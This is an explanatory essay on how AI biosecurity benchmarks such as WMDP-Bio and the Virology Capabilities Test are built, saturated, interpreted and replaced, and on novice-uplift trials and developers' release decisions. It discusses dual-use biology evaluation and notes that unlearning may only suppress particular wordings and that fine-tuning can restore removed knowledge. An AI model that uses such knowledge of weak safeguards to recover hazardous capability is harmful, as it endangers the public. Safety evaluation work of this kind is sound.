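### How the writers kept the test safe to publish

Li and colleagues wrote their questions at the middle of three levels of hazard, between general biology and information that could directly help someone build a weapon. Each question is about a precursor, neighbour or component of something at the most hazardous level.

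Suppose a locksmiths' association wants a public quiz that identifies people who could open a particular safe, but doesn't teach anyone how. A precursor question might ask how combination locks work, because a safecracker has to learn that first. A neighbour question might ask about a similar safe that nobody sells any more. A component question might ask about only one of the tools. Anyone who can open the safe should do well on this quiz, but so should someone who has read a lot about locks and never touched one.

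Specialists then reviewed the questions, using their own judgement of the risks to flag any that seemed too sensitive. Li and colleagues immediately removed every flagged question. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists checked each question in those fields. Finally, Li and colleagues assessed, with advice from outside lawyers, whether publishing the test would comply with US export rules, which cover some technical information as well as goods.

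Li and colleagues decided that not every area of dual-use biology could appear in a public test, so some subjects never reached the reviewers. For the last stage of an attack, for example, they relied on questions about past weapons programmes and added nothing about potential pandemic pathogens. The public test therefore lacks both the questions that experts wrote but withheld and those they never wrote, and only the withheld questions can be tested on a model.

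### Whether safe questions have to be easy

Ho and Berg thought that many WMDP questions resemble those in a science quiz, and that the test covers hazardous knowledge in a "textbook-like fashion". They contrasted it with SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on that test, on questions from their own specialities.

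Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, which introduces a rival way of writing such tests. They argue that existing benchmarks spread separate questions over many topics and miss the links between them, and that the questions are often too generic to resemble what an attacker would ask. A test made of harmless components can hardly avoid missing those links, since much of the danger may lie in how the components fit together.

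Scores from the same period partly support the comparison with textbooks. Li and colleagues also tested their models on MMLU, a general quiz covering 57 subjects. Zephyr-7B scored 65.3% on MMLU's college biology questions, almost the same as its 65.5% on WMDP-Bio. GPT-4 scored 93.9% on college biology and Yi-34B scored 88.2%, each about 12 points higher than its WMDP-Bio score. WMDP-Bio was therefore somewhat harder than a college biology quiz for the stronger models.

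But keeping questions safe doesn't seem to be enough to make a test easy. WMDP's chemistry questions were written by the same method and went through the same extra checks as its biology questions, yet Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and GPT-4 all scored 21 or 22 points lower on chemistry. In May 2026, the four models that Meta tested still scored 10 to 17 points lower on chemistry. Refusals explain almost none of this gap, since only gpt-oss-120b refused any questions, and it refused fewer than 2% in either subject.

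The cybersecurity questions had a lighter review, without the two extra specialists, and were even harder for GPT-4. Nearly half of the original 2,225 questions involved reviewing code or analyzing network data. A model has to work out the answers to these questions even if the code is harmless. LAB-Bench's CloningScenarios was also not meant to contain anything dangerous, and it was still hard for models in 2025.

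Safe questions can evidently be hard if they require several steps of reasoning. WMDP-Bio's questions mostly ask for facts, and many came from open-access papers that models had probably been trained on. The safety rules may have led the writers to choose such questions, because a question about how to carry out a procedure is more likely to be sensitive than one about a published finding. But the writers could have followed the rules without writing a test that models could largely answer from memory.

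### What the withheld questions show

Li and colleagues withheld 122 sensitive biology questions and used them to check whether the public test was a good proxy. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored about the same on both sets, so the withheld questions were not noticeably harder for these two models.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because danger and difficulty are different things. The code for an office alarm may be only four digits long, but it would be more useful to a burglar than the history of the alarm company, which is much harder to remember. Reviewers were looking for questions that might help an attacker, and some of those could have had well-known answers.

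There were also too few withheld questions to change the scores much. Suppose a model gets 90% on the 1,273 public questions and can only guess at the 122 withheld ones. Adding them back would lower its score to about 84%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's score in 2024, when the public set had 1,520 questions, would have fallen from 81.6% to about 77%, so the test would still have started with high scores.

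But with only 122 questions, the check has a margin of error of about eight points, so the withheld questions could have been somewhat harder without anyone noticing. The models tested, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, were also modest. A frontier model that has learned nearly everything in the public set might do worse on the withheld questions if less has been written about their subjects.

The same people also wrote both sets in the same format, probably from similar sources. If they tended to make the right answer the longest, they presumably did so in both sets. A weak model could then score similarly on both partly by exploiting the same cues. A choices-only test on the 122 questions would help rule this out, but only someone with access to them could run it.

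The biggest gap is the material that nobody turned into questions. If the most dangerous knowledge is also the hardest to find, experts might have avoided writing questions about it, and we could learn nothing about it from the 122 questions.

Nobody seems to have published a newer model's score on the withheld set. Anthropic has its own private test of 33 questions on biological weapons and included the results in its report on Claude Opus 4. But *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares such reports with a proposed reporting standard, found the description too brief for readers to interpret the results. For example, it was unclear whether the questions required more than recalling facts. Publishing a single example question would have helped. A 33-question test also has a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points, so it could easily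 miss a moderate difference in difficulty.

A test that replaces tightly controlled pathogens with safer substitutes could overstate or understate what a model knows about the controlled ones. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* that there is usually less public information about laboratory work with a tightly controlled pathogen than with a common laboratory species. But if the pathogen was once used as a weapon, there may be a great deal of historical writing about it, and a model could know more about it than about the substitute. This applies only partly to WMDP-Bio, which includes questions about historical weapons.

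### Why a test of unlearning needs high scores

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and a determined user may find a way to get it out. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge without affecting what the model knows about other subjects, so researchers test both kinds of knowledge before and after unlearning.

Li and colleagues developed an unlearning method alongside the test. In the revised version, called RMU, they continue training the model on two kinds of text. When the model reads papers on hazardous biology, the training pushes its activations (the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text) towards a fixed random pattern, which makes it hard for the rest of the model to use them. When it reads ordinary Wikipedia text, the training keeps its activations close to those of the original model. The quantity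 that training tries to minimize is

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss measures how far the model's activations on hazardous text are from the random pattern, and the retain loss measures how far its activations on ordinary text are from the original ones. A larger α gives more weight to protecting the model's other knowledge.

The table shows Li and colleagues' results from applying RMU and three older methods to Zephyr-7B. The model's starting score on WMDP-Bio is slightly lower here than the 65.5% in the first version of the paper.

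| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU, all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 58.1% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 44.7% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 40.7% |
| SCRUB | 43.8% | 51.2% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 57.1% |

WMDP-Bio separates these methods well. Their scores span more than 32 points, and the smallest gap between neighbouring scores is 4.2 points, slightly more than the margin of error. RMU brought the model's score close to the 25% expected from guessing while lowering its MMLU score by only one point.

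This works because Zephyr-7B began nearly 39 points above chance, so its score had plenty of room to fall. On the cybersecurity questions it began at 44.0%, only 19 points above chance. If a test were so hard that a model scored 27% before unlearning, researchers could learn almost nothing from a score of 25% afterwards.

Ranking frontier models requires room for scores to rise. GPT-4 started almost 57 points above chance but only about 18 below a perfect score, which would have suited an unlearning experiment, where scores need room to fall, much better than a comparison with later models.

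Ho and Berg suggest the focus on unlearning may be why the questions resemble a quiz. That focus did affect what Li and colleagues asked about, though they don't say they made the test easy on purpose. They mainly chose knowledge that is useful for attack, because removing defensive knowledge, such as safety procedures, would harm legitimate users. They give the history of weapons programmes as an example of biological knowledge that could safely be removed. That history is well documented, so a large model could easily have memorised it. Subjects that suit unlearning may therefore be poor for finding out which frontier model knows the most.

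### Why researchers still use it

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) describes WMDP as one of the two most widely used benchmarks for unlearning. The other, TOFU, tests whether a model can forget facts about invented authors. WMDP is free and quick to score, and its subject is closer than TOFU's to the knowledge that developers want to remove. Researchers can also register to download Li and colleagues' collection of papers, and can compare their results with those of earlier methods. Many work with small open models, which still score far enough from both chance and the ceiling for the test to be useful.

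Convenience is also a reason WMDP is still used to assess new models. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* included results on all 408 chemistry questions and described the test as a standardized, public proxy for hazardous knowledge. It added that a higher score means a model recovers more of that knowledge and is not evidence of good safeguards.

Even for unlearning, a low score can be misleading. Li and colleagues assumed that removing knowledge of precursors, neighbours and components would also remove much of the dangerous knowledge. They reported that unlearning also worked on the withheld questions, which supported this assumption. But unlearning also removed some harmless knowledge. In the first version of the experiment, Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance, while its score on the college biology questions barely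 changed, falling from 65.3% to 64.6%.

Rinberg and colleagues tested how far the effects of unlearning spread to related topics. They identified 584 topics in WMDP-Bio, found related Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each, and used an AI model to generate roughly 353,000 new questions from the articles. They then tested versions of Llama 3 8B produced by eight unlearning methods. Accuracy generally fell most near the original topics and less further away. But it fell much less on new questions about the same topics than on WMDP-Bio itself, which suggests that the methods had mostly suppressed particular wordings.

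Part of that difference may be harmless, because a question written from Wikipedia could ask for a general fact that the researchers never wanted to remove, while WMDP-Bio's questions often came from specialist papers. The withheld questions also resembled the public ones much more closely than Rinberg and colleagues' questions did, so unlearning could easily work on the withheld questions but not on theirs. A developer who wants to show that a model has lost its knowledge of a topic should at least reword the WMDP-Bio questions and test the model again.

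## Deciding what a high score says about risk

Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score on WMDP-Bio probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. But a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts it knows into the sequence of steps needed to create a weapon.

A driving theory test is similar. Failing it is good evidence that someone isn't ready to drive, because drivers need to be able to read road signs. Passing it is much weaker evidence that someone is ready, because many people who pass have barely driven.

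WMDP-Bio was most useful for ruling out danger, and saturation has largely ended that use. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models could help an attacker, and that all 20 score above 60% on a quiz. If only 10 of the 80 harmless models also score above 60%, a low score rules out danger for the other 70. A high score is informative too, because it raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 67% (20 out of 30). If the harmless models then improve until 75 of them score above 60%, a low score rules out danger for only five models, and a high score raises the chance of danger to just 21% (20 out of 95).

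*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, and includes an invented example of such a cut-off. In it, a score below 60%, the level of human novices, is strong evidence that a model lacks the capability of concern. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the capability, and calls for further testing. With a similar cut-off on WMDP-Bio, set at the expert baseline of 61%, even Zephyr-7B would have scored too high in March 2024 to rule out the capability.

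A developer can't draw a conclusion about risk from a high score alone. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists what else is needed in the plan for a working group on biological evaluations. The developer has to specify who the attacker is, where they would work and what route they would take to cause harm. It also needs evidence that the measured capability would weaken an obstacle on that route or make the harm more severe.

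### What scores of 40%, 86% and 91% allow a reader to conclude

A score of 40% on WMDP-Bio is low. Always picking the longest option would score slightly higher, and correcting for blind guessing reduces the 40% to 20%. If the test was run properly, a developer could fairly write that the model, working from memory, lacks most of the knowledge the questions cover.

It helps to check for refusals first, because a model that would get 90% of the questions right but refuses just over half of them also scores 40% if refusals count as wrong. The score also applies only to the model as tested. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use facts supplied in the prompt, and Li and colleagues warn that users can restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new text). A low score is therefore less reassuring for a model that people can download and retrain.

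A model that scores 86% knows most of the published facts behind the questions, and the test can no longer rule out that it could help an attacker. Finding out whether it could requires a different test. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b both scored about 86%, but their scores on practical virology problems differed by 13 points.

A model that scores 91% answers about 64 more questions correctly than one that scores 86%. The margin of error on that gap is about 2.5 points, so if the testers used the same method, the higher-scoring model almost certainly knows more of the material. But the conclusion about risk is the same at both scores unless someone shows that the extra correct answers concern an obstacle that would otherwise stop an attacker, which no one can tell from a total score.

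### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, as a precaution. Its policy called for these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's tests had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but the company said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for this model in the way it had been for earlier ones.

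The decision prompted Ho and Berg to review the biological risk evaluations of eight companies in June 2025. They found that automatically graded question sets made up four of Anthropic's ten evaluations (40%), two of OpenAI's four (50%) and four of Google DeepMind's five (80%). These percentages are based on few tests and don't show how much each test influenced a decision. Meta gave almost no details of its tests, and Ho and Berg found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

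The other evaluations were often harder to interpret than the quizzes. Anthropic, for example, ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without the model. Its threshold for significant additional risk was five times the performance of people who had only the internet. Ho and Berg pointed out that the internet group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores could exceed 100%, and Anthropic's report didn't give the range of possible scores.

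Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the evaluations revealed so little. But they thought that what the evaluations did reveal made the danger plausible, so they judged that Anthropic was largely justified in applying the protections.

A company that reasons this way may never be able to lift such precautions. A harder test doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model could fail a test that is harder than anything an attacker needs and still be useful to the attacker. A low score rules out danger most convincingly when the test is easier than the real task, since a model that fails the easier one will presumably fail the harder one. A good test for ruling out danger therefore has to be easier than the real task but too hard for harmless models, and such a test becomes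 more difficult to write as ordinary models improve.

### Hands-on skill and access to a laboratory

Some sceptics doubt that even a perfect score on a written test would matter much, because making a biological weapon takes physical skill. Ho and Berg call this somatic tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing. A surgeon can describe how to tie a knot inside a patient, but reading the description doesn't give anyone else the skill to tie it. Neither multiple-choice tests nor trials in which people only write plans measure this skill.

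Ho and Berg reply that expert virologists don't seem to regard physical skill as much more important than the other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge, such as what to suspect when an experiment fails, can also be put into words. High scores on questions about such knowledge, like those in SecureBio's virology test, should make sceptics somewhat more concerned. This argument is much weaker for WMDP-Bio, which mostly tests knowledge of published facts.

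Sceptics also argue that an attacker needs a laboratory. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg describe the necessary facilities as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed." Many people already have access to a laboratory, but someone who works in a well-equipped one probably has some training, so tests of whether a model can help complete beginners may be less relevant to them.

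Both objections concern the physical world, and Ho and Berg thought that answering them would probably take laboratory trials. They warned that such trials could also mislead. A trial that provides a working laboratory removes an obstacle that a real attacker might face, and one that lasts a few weeks gives participants less time than a determined attacker would have.

### What novices achieved with the models

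Two trials published in 2026 tested whether models that do well on biology questions also help people. Both gave novices access to leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, tested people on computer-based tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered questions from several sets, including LAB-Bench, sometimes with the models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks either with the models or with only the internet. The longest allowed up to 13 hours.

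Access to the models raised novices' accuracy roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 4.16 from this study, but that is an odds ratio. On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, above the expert average.

These results support a link between a model's score and how much it helps people, at least with answering questions. But on LAB-Bench, novices with access to the models averaged 42.2%, while a model working alone scored 60.5%. Some correct information the models could produce never reached the novices' final answers, perhaps because novices couldn't tell good advice from bad. A developer who reports only the model's score may therefore overstate how much the model would help a beginner.

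Novices did not clearly benefit from the models on one long virology task, scoring 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the paper the task was based on, and they suspect this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, a model's knowledge of published work may add little for someone who already has the right paper. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

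The study also can't show that scores on question sets predict anything beyond performance on other question sets and computer tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory, over 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They chose the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA, cloning questions and SecureBio's virology test, and had the models' safety filters switched off.

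The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within chance. On the cell task alone, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

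The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. People with the models also got further through the individual steps, even when they didn't finish. Novices using models from 2025 therefore probably get a modest benefit and are unlikely to get a very large one.

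The trial also complicates the objection about physical skill. More than half of the people with only the internet succeeded at growing cells, which was expected to be difficult because it depends on careful technique and a trained eye. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People did much worse at assembling DNA, partly because they had to choose the right sequences and materials, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. Newer models may make fewer of these errors in knowledge and reasoning, so the result could be different today.

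Together, the trials suggest that a high score is evidence that a model can help a novice answer difficult questions, but poor evidence that it can help a novice finish an experiment. Neither trial tested trained biologists in a laboratory. Trained biologists could benefit more than novices because they would be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful follow-up questions.

### When a comparison with released models is enough

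Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often avoid the question of absolute risk. They argue that a new model adds little danger if it is no more capable than those already available. Meta used this argument for Code World Model, which scored at or below the level of three other open models across its biology and chemistry tests. Reflection, which developed Beam, made a similar argument in November 2026 after comparing Beam with 12 open models.

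The logic is sound as far as it goes, because an attacker gains nothing by switching to a weaker model. But it depends on several conditions:

- **The older models must be impossible to withdraw.** This is true of models that people have already downloaded. A company can restrict or shut down a model that runs only on its own servers.
- **The test must be able to show a difference.** When every strong model scores near the ceiling, a much more dangerous one would also score "no higher". Meta's argument survives this objection because Code World Model was eight points below the best open model on WMDP-Bio and also trailed the best on harder tests.
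- **The comparison must cover what attackers could turn the models into.** Meta did not test what would happen if someone retrained its model for harmful purposes. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Two models with equal scores at release might not be equal after retraining.
- **The new model must not be much easier to use.** Reflection says that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many models in its class. If that puts the same knowledge within reach of more people, equal scores don't mean equal risk.

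Small increases can also add up. Suppose each new model scores two points higher than the best existing one, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. After ten releases, the best model scores 20 points higher than the original, although no single release seemed to add any risk. A developer can detect the total increase by comparing each new model with the same older models as well as with the latest one.

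Beam shows how much depends on the choice of test. The biology section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* relies mainly on tests from SecureBio, including one on laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, and doesn't use WMDP-Bio or LAB-Bench. Beam came first on the pathogen test with 61%, but four other models scored at least 60%. The test has only 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of nearly ten points, so Beam could be several points better than the others or no better at all. Reflection still rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning no material increase over comparable open models.

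Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 novices each wrote a plan for a dangerous laboratory project, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The many zeros partly support this, but no group worked without AI, so the trial couldn't directly measure how much either model helped.

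### How developers use and report the tests now

Some model reports still include WMDP-Bio. xAI listed it for Grok 4.6 in August 2026. Meta used it in May 2026 as part of a larger set of evidence that included three LAB-Bench subsets, which are also public, and several private tests on laboratory skills and dangerous agents.

A few more points on WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge of published facts, would do little to settle whether a leading closed model can help experts create new kinds of weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

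Harder question sets are running into the same problem. SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that the model exceeded every expert score on its question sets. Results on multi-step tasks were strong but less conclusive. Anthropic had already changed its policy in February 2026 to put less emphasis on thresholds that rule a capability in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of its report on Claude Mythos Preview.

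Clear reporting matters more when developers rely on an overall assessment, because readers can't compare a score with a published threshold. The STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and scoring of the test, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. Under the standard, developers should state, among other things, which scores would rule a capability in or out and whether they decided this before running the test. The information has to be in the report itself. The expert baseline in xAI's cards doesn't meet the standard because it is unexplained. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a report could meet every criterion and still describe a poor test or a dangerous model.

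Three of the standard's developers then applied it to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they found that at least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, and fully met eight. But for any single test, Google DeepMind's report met at most five of 19 applicable criteria, even in part, and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23. The companies published all three reports before the standard existed, so these figures describe their reporting habits at the time, not a failure to keep a promise, and may be out of date.

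None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of how testers drew out the models' abilities, and no specific results that would have changed their conclusions. Security explains some of these gaps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* classifies results on public benchmarks as suitable for publication but reserves detailed methods and fully specified threat models for trusted networks. Outsiders are therefore likely to see a model's WMDP-Bio score even when private tests had more influence on the decision to release the model.

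Some missing details, such as the question format, would be harmless to publish and could change how readers interpret a score. OpenAI used a format with one correct option per question when it tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an early version of SecureBio's virology test. It reported that both models scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio tested the same models in its harder format, in which a model has to select every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

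## Repairing or replacing a saturated question set

A developer whose question set no longer separates strong models can repair the old questions, require a stricter answer format or pay experts to write a new test. These options take anywhere from an afternoon of computing to months of work by dozens of specialists. Almost any of these changes will lower scores, but lower scores don't by themselves mean that the test is more informative.

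### Repairs that keep the old questions

The easiest repair is to drop questions. RAND's researchers used item response theory to identify the questions that were still informative. *Deep Ignorance* used a choices-only test to find questions whose answer choices give away the answer, and removing them left a robust subset of 868.

Dropping easy questions makes differences between models easier to see but adds no evidence. The hypothetical model that doubled its success on WMDP-Bio's 173 hardest questions gained about 35 correct answers. Those answers raise its score by less than three percentage points on the full test and by 20 on the 173 alone, but a question-by-question comparison on the full test would already have shown the same gain.

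The hardest questions are also the most likely to be faulty. If 5% of WMDP-Bio's answer keys are wrong, that is about 64 questions. Strong models should miss nearly all of these, so faulty questions could make up more than a third of the 173 hard ones. An expert needs to read the hard questions before anyone relies on them.

Another repair is to hide the options and have the model write its answer. This stops it from eliminating distractors, but someone then has to grade the answers.

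A third repair keeps automatic marking. *Deep Ignorance* gave a model each question followed by just one of the four options, as if it were the answer, and recorded the probability the model assigned to that text. It repeated this for every option and took the most probable one as the model's choice. The model can't compare the options because it never sees them together.

The researchers had to correct for length, because every extra word makes a text less probable. If a model gives each word of a four-word option a probability of 50% and each word of a twelve-word option 60%, the short option as a whole has a probability of about 6% and the long one only 0.2%. Averaging the logarithms of the word probabilities in each option gives the long option the higher score.

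The researchers used OpenAI's o3 to find the questions that don't work in this format, such as those with "All of the above" among the options. Removing these 197 questions left 1,076. One of the removed questions was the one about natural epidemics and deliberate attacks, whose answer key may be wrong.

This method mainly suits researchers who work with open models, because companies that sell access to closed models don't usually reveal the probability a model assigns to a given piece of text. The format also doesn't let a model reason before it answers, which is how the strongest models get their best results.

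These repairs don't change what the questions are about, so a model that has memorised an open-access paper can still give any answer the paper contains. Strong models would also score high on a repaired WMDP-Bio from the start, since Llama 4 Maverick must already have answered at least 80% of the robust subset correctly.

### Asking for every correct answer

A stricter format presents several statements and asks the model to select all the true ones. Five statements allow 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, or 31 if at least one statement must be true, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option question.

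SecureBio's tests use this format with four to ten statements per question. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a model earns a mark only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones, so a model that judges four out of five statements correctly gets no mark. The last column below assumes that mistakes on different statements are independent.

| Statements in the question | Chance of a correct random guess | Score of someone who judges 90% of statements correctly |
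|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7% | 66% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |

A score of 59% in this format can therefore reflect a lot of knowledge. The format also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 2% of individual statements, nearly 10% of five-statement questions contain a mistake, and a model that knows all the material is marked wrong on each of them.

Testers can't turn WMDP-Bio into a select-all-that-apply test just by changing the instructions. Each question has only one correct option, and a model that detected this could go back to picking the best of four. Experts would have to write and check more true statements, which is much of the work of writing a new test.

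### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio chose the more expensive option with its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Each question describes a problem in a virology experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. A harmless question in the same style might describe yeast that stopped growing after a student moved it to a new incubator, and ask which of six explanations fit.

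According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. They averaged almost six years of research experience, and SecureBio recruited many of them at a virology conference. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then had non-experts try the questions using web search and removed any that the non-experts could answer. It also left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. The final test had 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

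Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The strict scoring makes both figures look low. If every question had five statements, an expert who judged 74% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and a model that judged 85% correctly would score about 44%. Some of the room for models to improve on the test therefore comes from its format. OpenAI's results support this, since o3 scored 59% when each question had a single correct option.

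Specialists' poor scores in their own fields are harder to explain. Each answer key is what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse at identifying the consensus than it had expected. Models may do better because they have learned from the writing of hundreds of specialists. Some of the answers could also be matters of opinion. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently gave a different answer from the key, and if the models are right, a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%.

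### Whether harder questions only delay saturation

The VCT left room for models to improve further, but it was never much use for showing when they would overtake a typical expert. The first model to beat the median virologist, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the results.

| Model | Score on the VCT | Share of experts the model outscored |
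|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release (April 2026) | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release (mid-2026) | About 54% | All |

By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had outscored every virologist who took the test, although it still got almost half of the questions wrong. SecureBio had seen only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, outscore them all.

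The test can still rank models, but it can't reliably separate those with close scores. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points, a range that presumably covers only the variation between repeated runs. The limited number of questions adds a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so GPT-5.6 Sol's two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

SecureBio's other tests have the same problem, because good questions are expensive and the tests are short. On the 200 questions of its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, five of the 13 open models in the Beam report scored between 51.8% and 52.3%. The test is too short to separate them, because each result has a margin of error of about seven points. It isn't saturated, since the models were far from a perfect score.

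World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, was designed to be exceptionally hard. Its 96 questions require rare specialist knowledge and written answers, and biologists with PhDs averaged no more than 14%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports a score of 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That gain is within the margin of error for so few questions, but the score is nearly five times the biologists' average.

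In July 2026 SecureBio released a second version of the VCT with 279 questions. Experts still scored lower than the best of the open (downloadable) models in the Beam report, GLM-5.2. On the 107 questions without images, experts scored 21.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%.

Harder questions keep a test useful for ranking models for much longer. GPT-4 was only 18 points short of a perfect score on WMDP-Bio the day the test came out, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was still about 46 points short on the original VCT more than a year after that test was published. But experts can't supply correct answers once models know more than they do, as Donoughe points out in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group. If a model's answer then differs from the answer key, either the model or the expert could be wrong.

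Donoughe proposes asking models to predict the results of new experiments, then using the actual results as the answer key. Someone has to run the experiments, though, and a surprising result like the white petunias would still make a poor question. Donoughe adds that the method doesn't suit new ideas, judgements or research directions, whose value may take years to become clear.

### LABBench2

When Laurent and colleagues replaced LAB-Bench, they made the tasks more like real research and required written answers for most of them, which helps explain the drop of 26 to 46 points in models' accuracy.

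For the new questions about figures, a model may receive the figure, the whole paper that contains it, or only the question, in which case it also has to find the paper. Scores were highest with the figure, lower with the whole paper, and lowest with only the question. By comparing these scores, a developer can see whether a model has trouble interpreting a figure or finding it, which the original FigQA couldn't show.

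The tasks on DNA sequences are the most promising for a test that has to last. As with SeqQA, the questions come from templates. Software turned each of the 20 templates into 20 questions, so any that models have memorised would be easy to replace. Many tasks have more than one right answer, so Laurent and colleagues wrote programs that check whether a model's design works in a simulation.

The total of 1,912 tasks overstates the variety because it counts 101 figure tasks and 100 table tasks three times each, once for each way of presenting them. Without the repeats, there are about 1,510. Only 14 are cloning tasks, which replace CloningScenarios and require the model to design a complete procedure. Each is worth about seven percentage points of the cloning score, and a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 26 points.

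Realism also makes scores harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 Pro did badly when sequences came in files, but only because the interface Laurent and colleagues used didn't accept the right file types. Access to tools such as code execution raised scores on the sequence and cloning tasks and narrowed the differences between models, so these tasks could saturate first.

LABBench2 is a harder test of research ability than its predecessor, but not necessarily a better test of risk. For example, its 241 questions about patents and clinical trials matter for drug development but have no obvious connection with weapons. A developer who wants a proxy for dangerous ability would do better to report scores on the protocol and cloning tasks separately.

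### What a replacement costs

Written answers need a grader, and experts are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use other models. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 models write instructions for common laboratory techniques and graded them automatically against a rubric. In preliminary checks, the automatic grader graded as well as human experts, but the researchers wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions.

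Even random grading errors make models look more alike. Suppose a grader marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right. A model that is right 90% of the time then scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, and one that is right 40% of the time scores 42%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 40, and a perfect model gets only 90%. A test with written answers can therefore have a low ceiling even if its questions are flawless.

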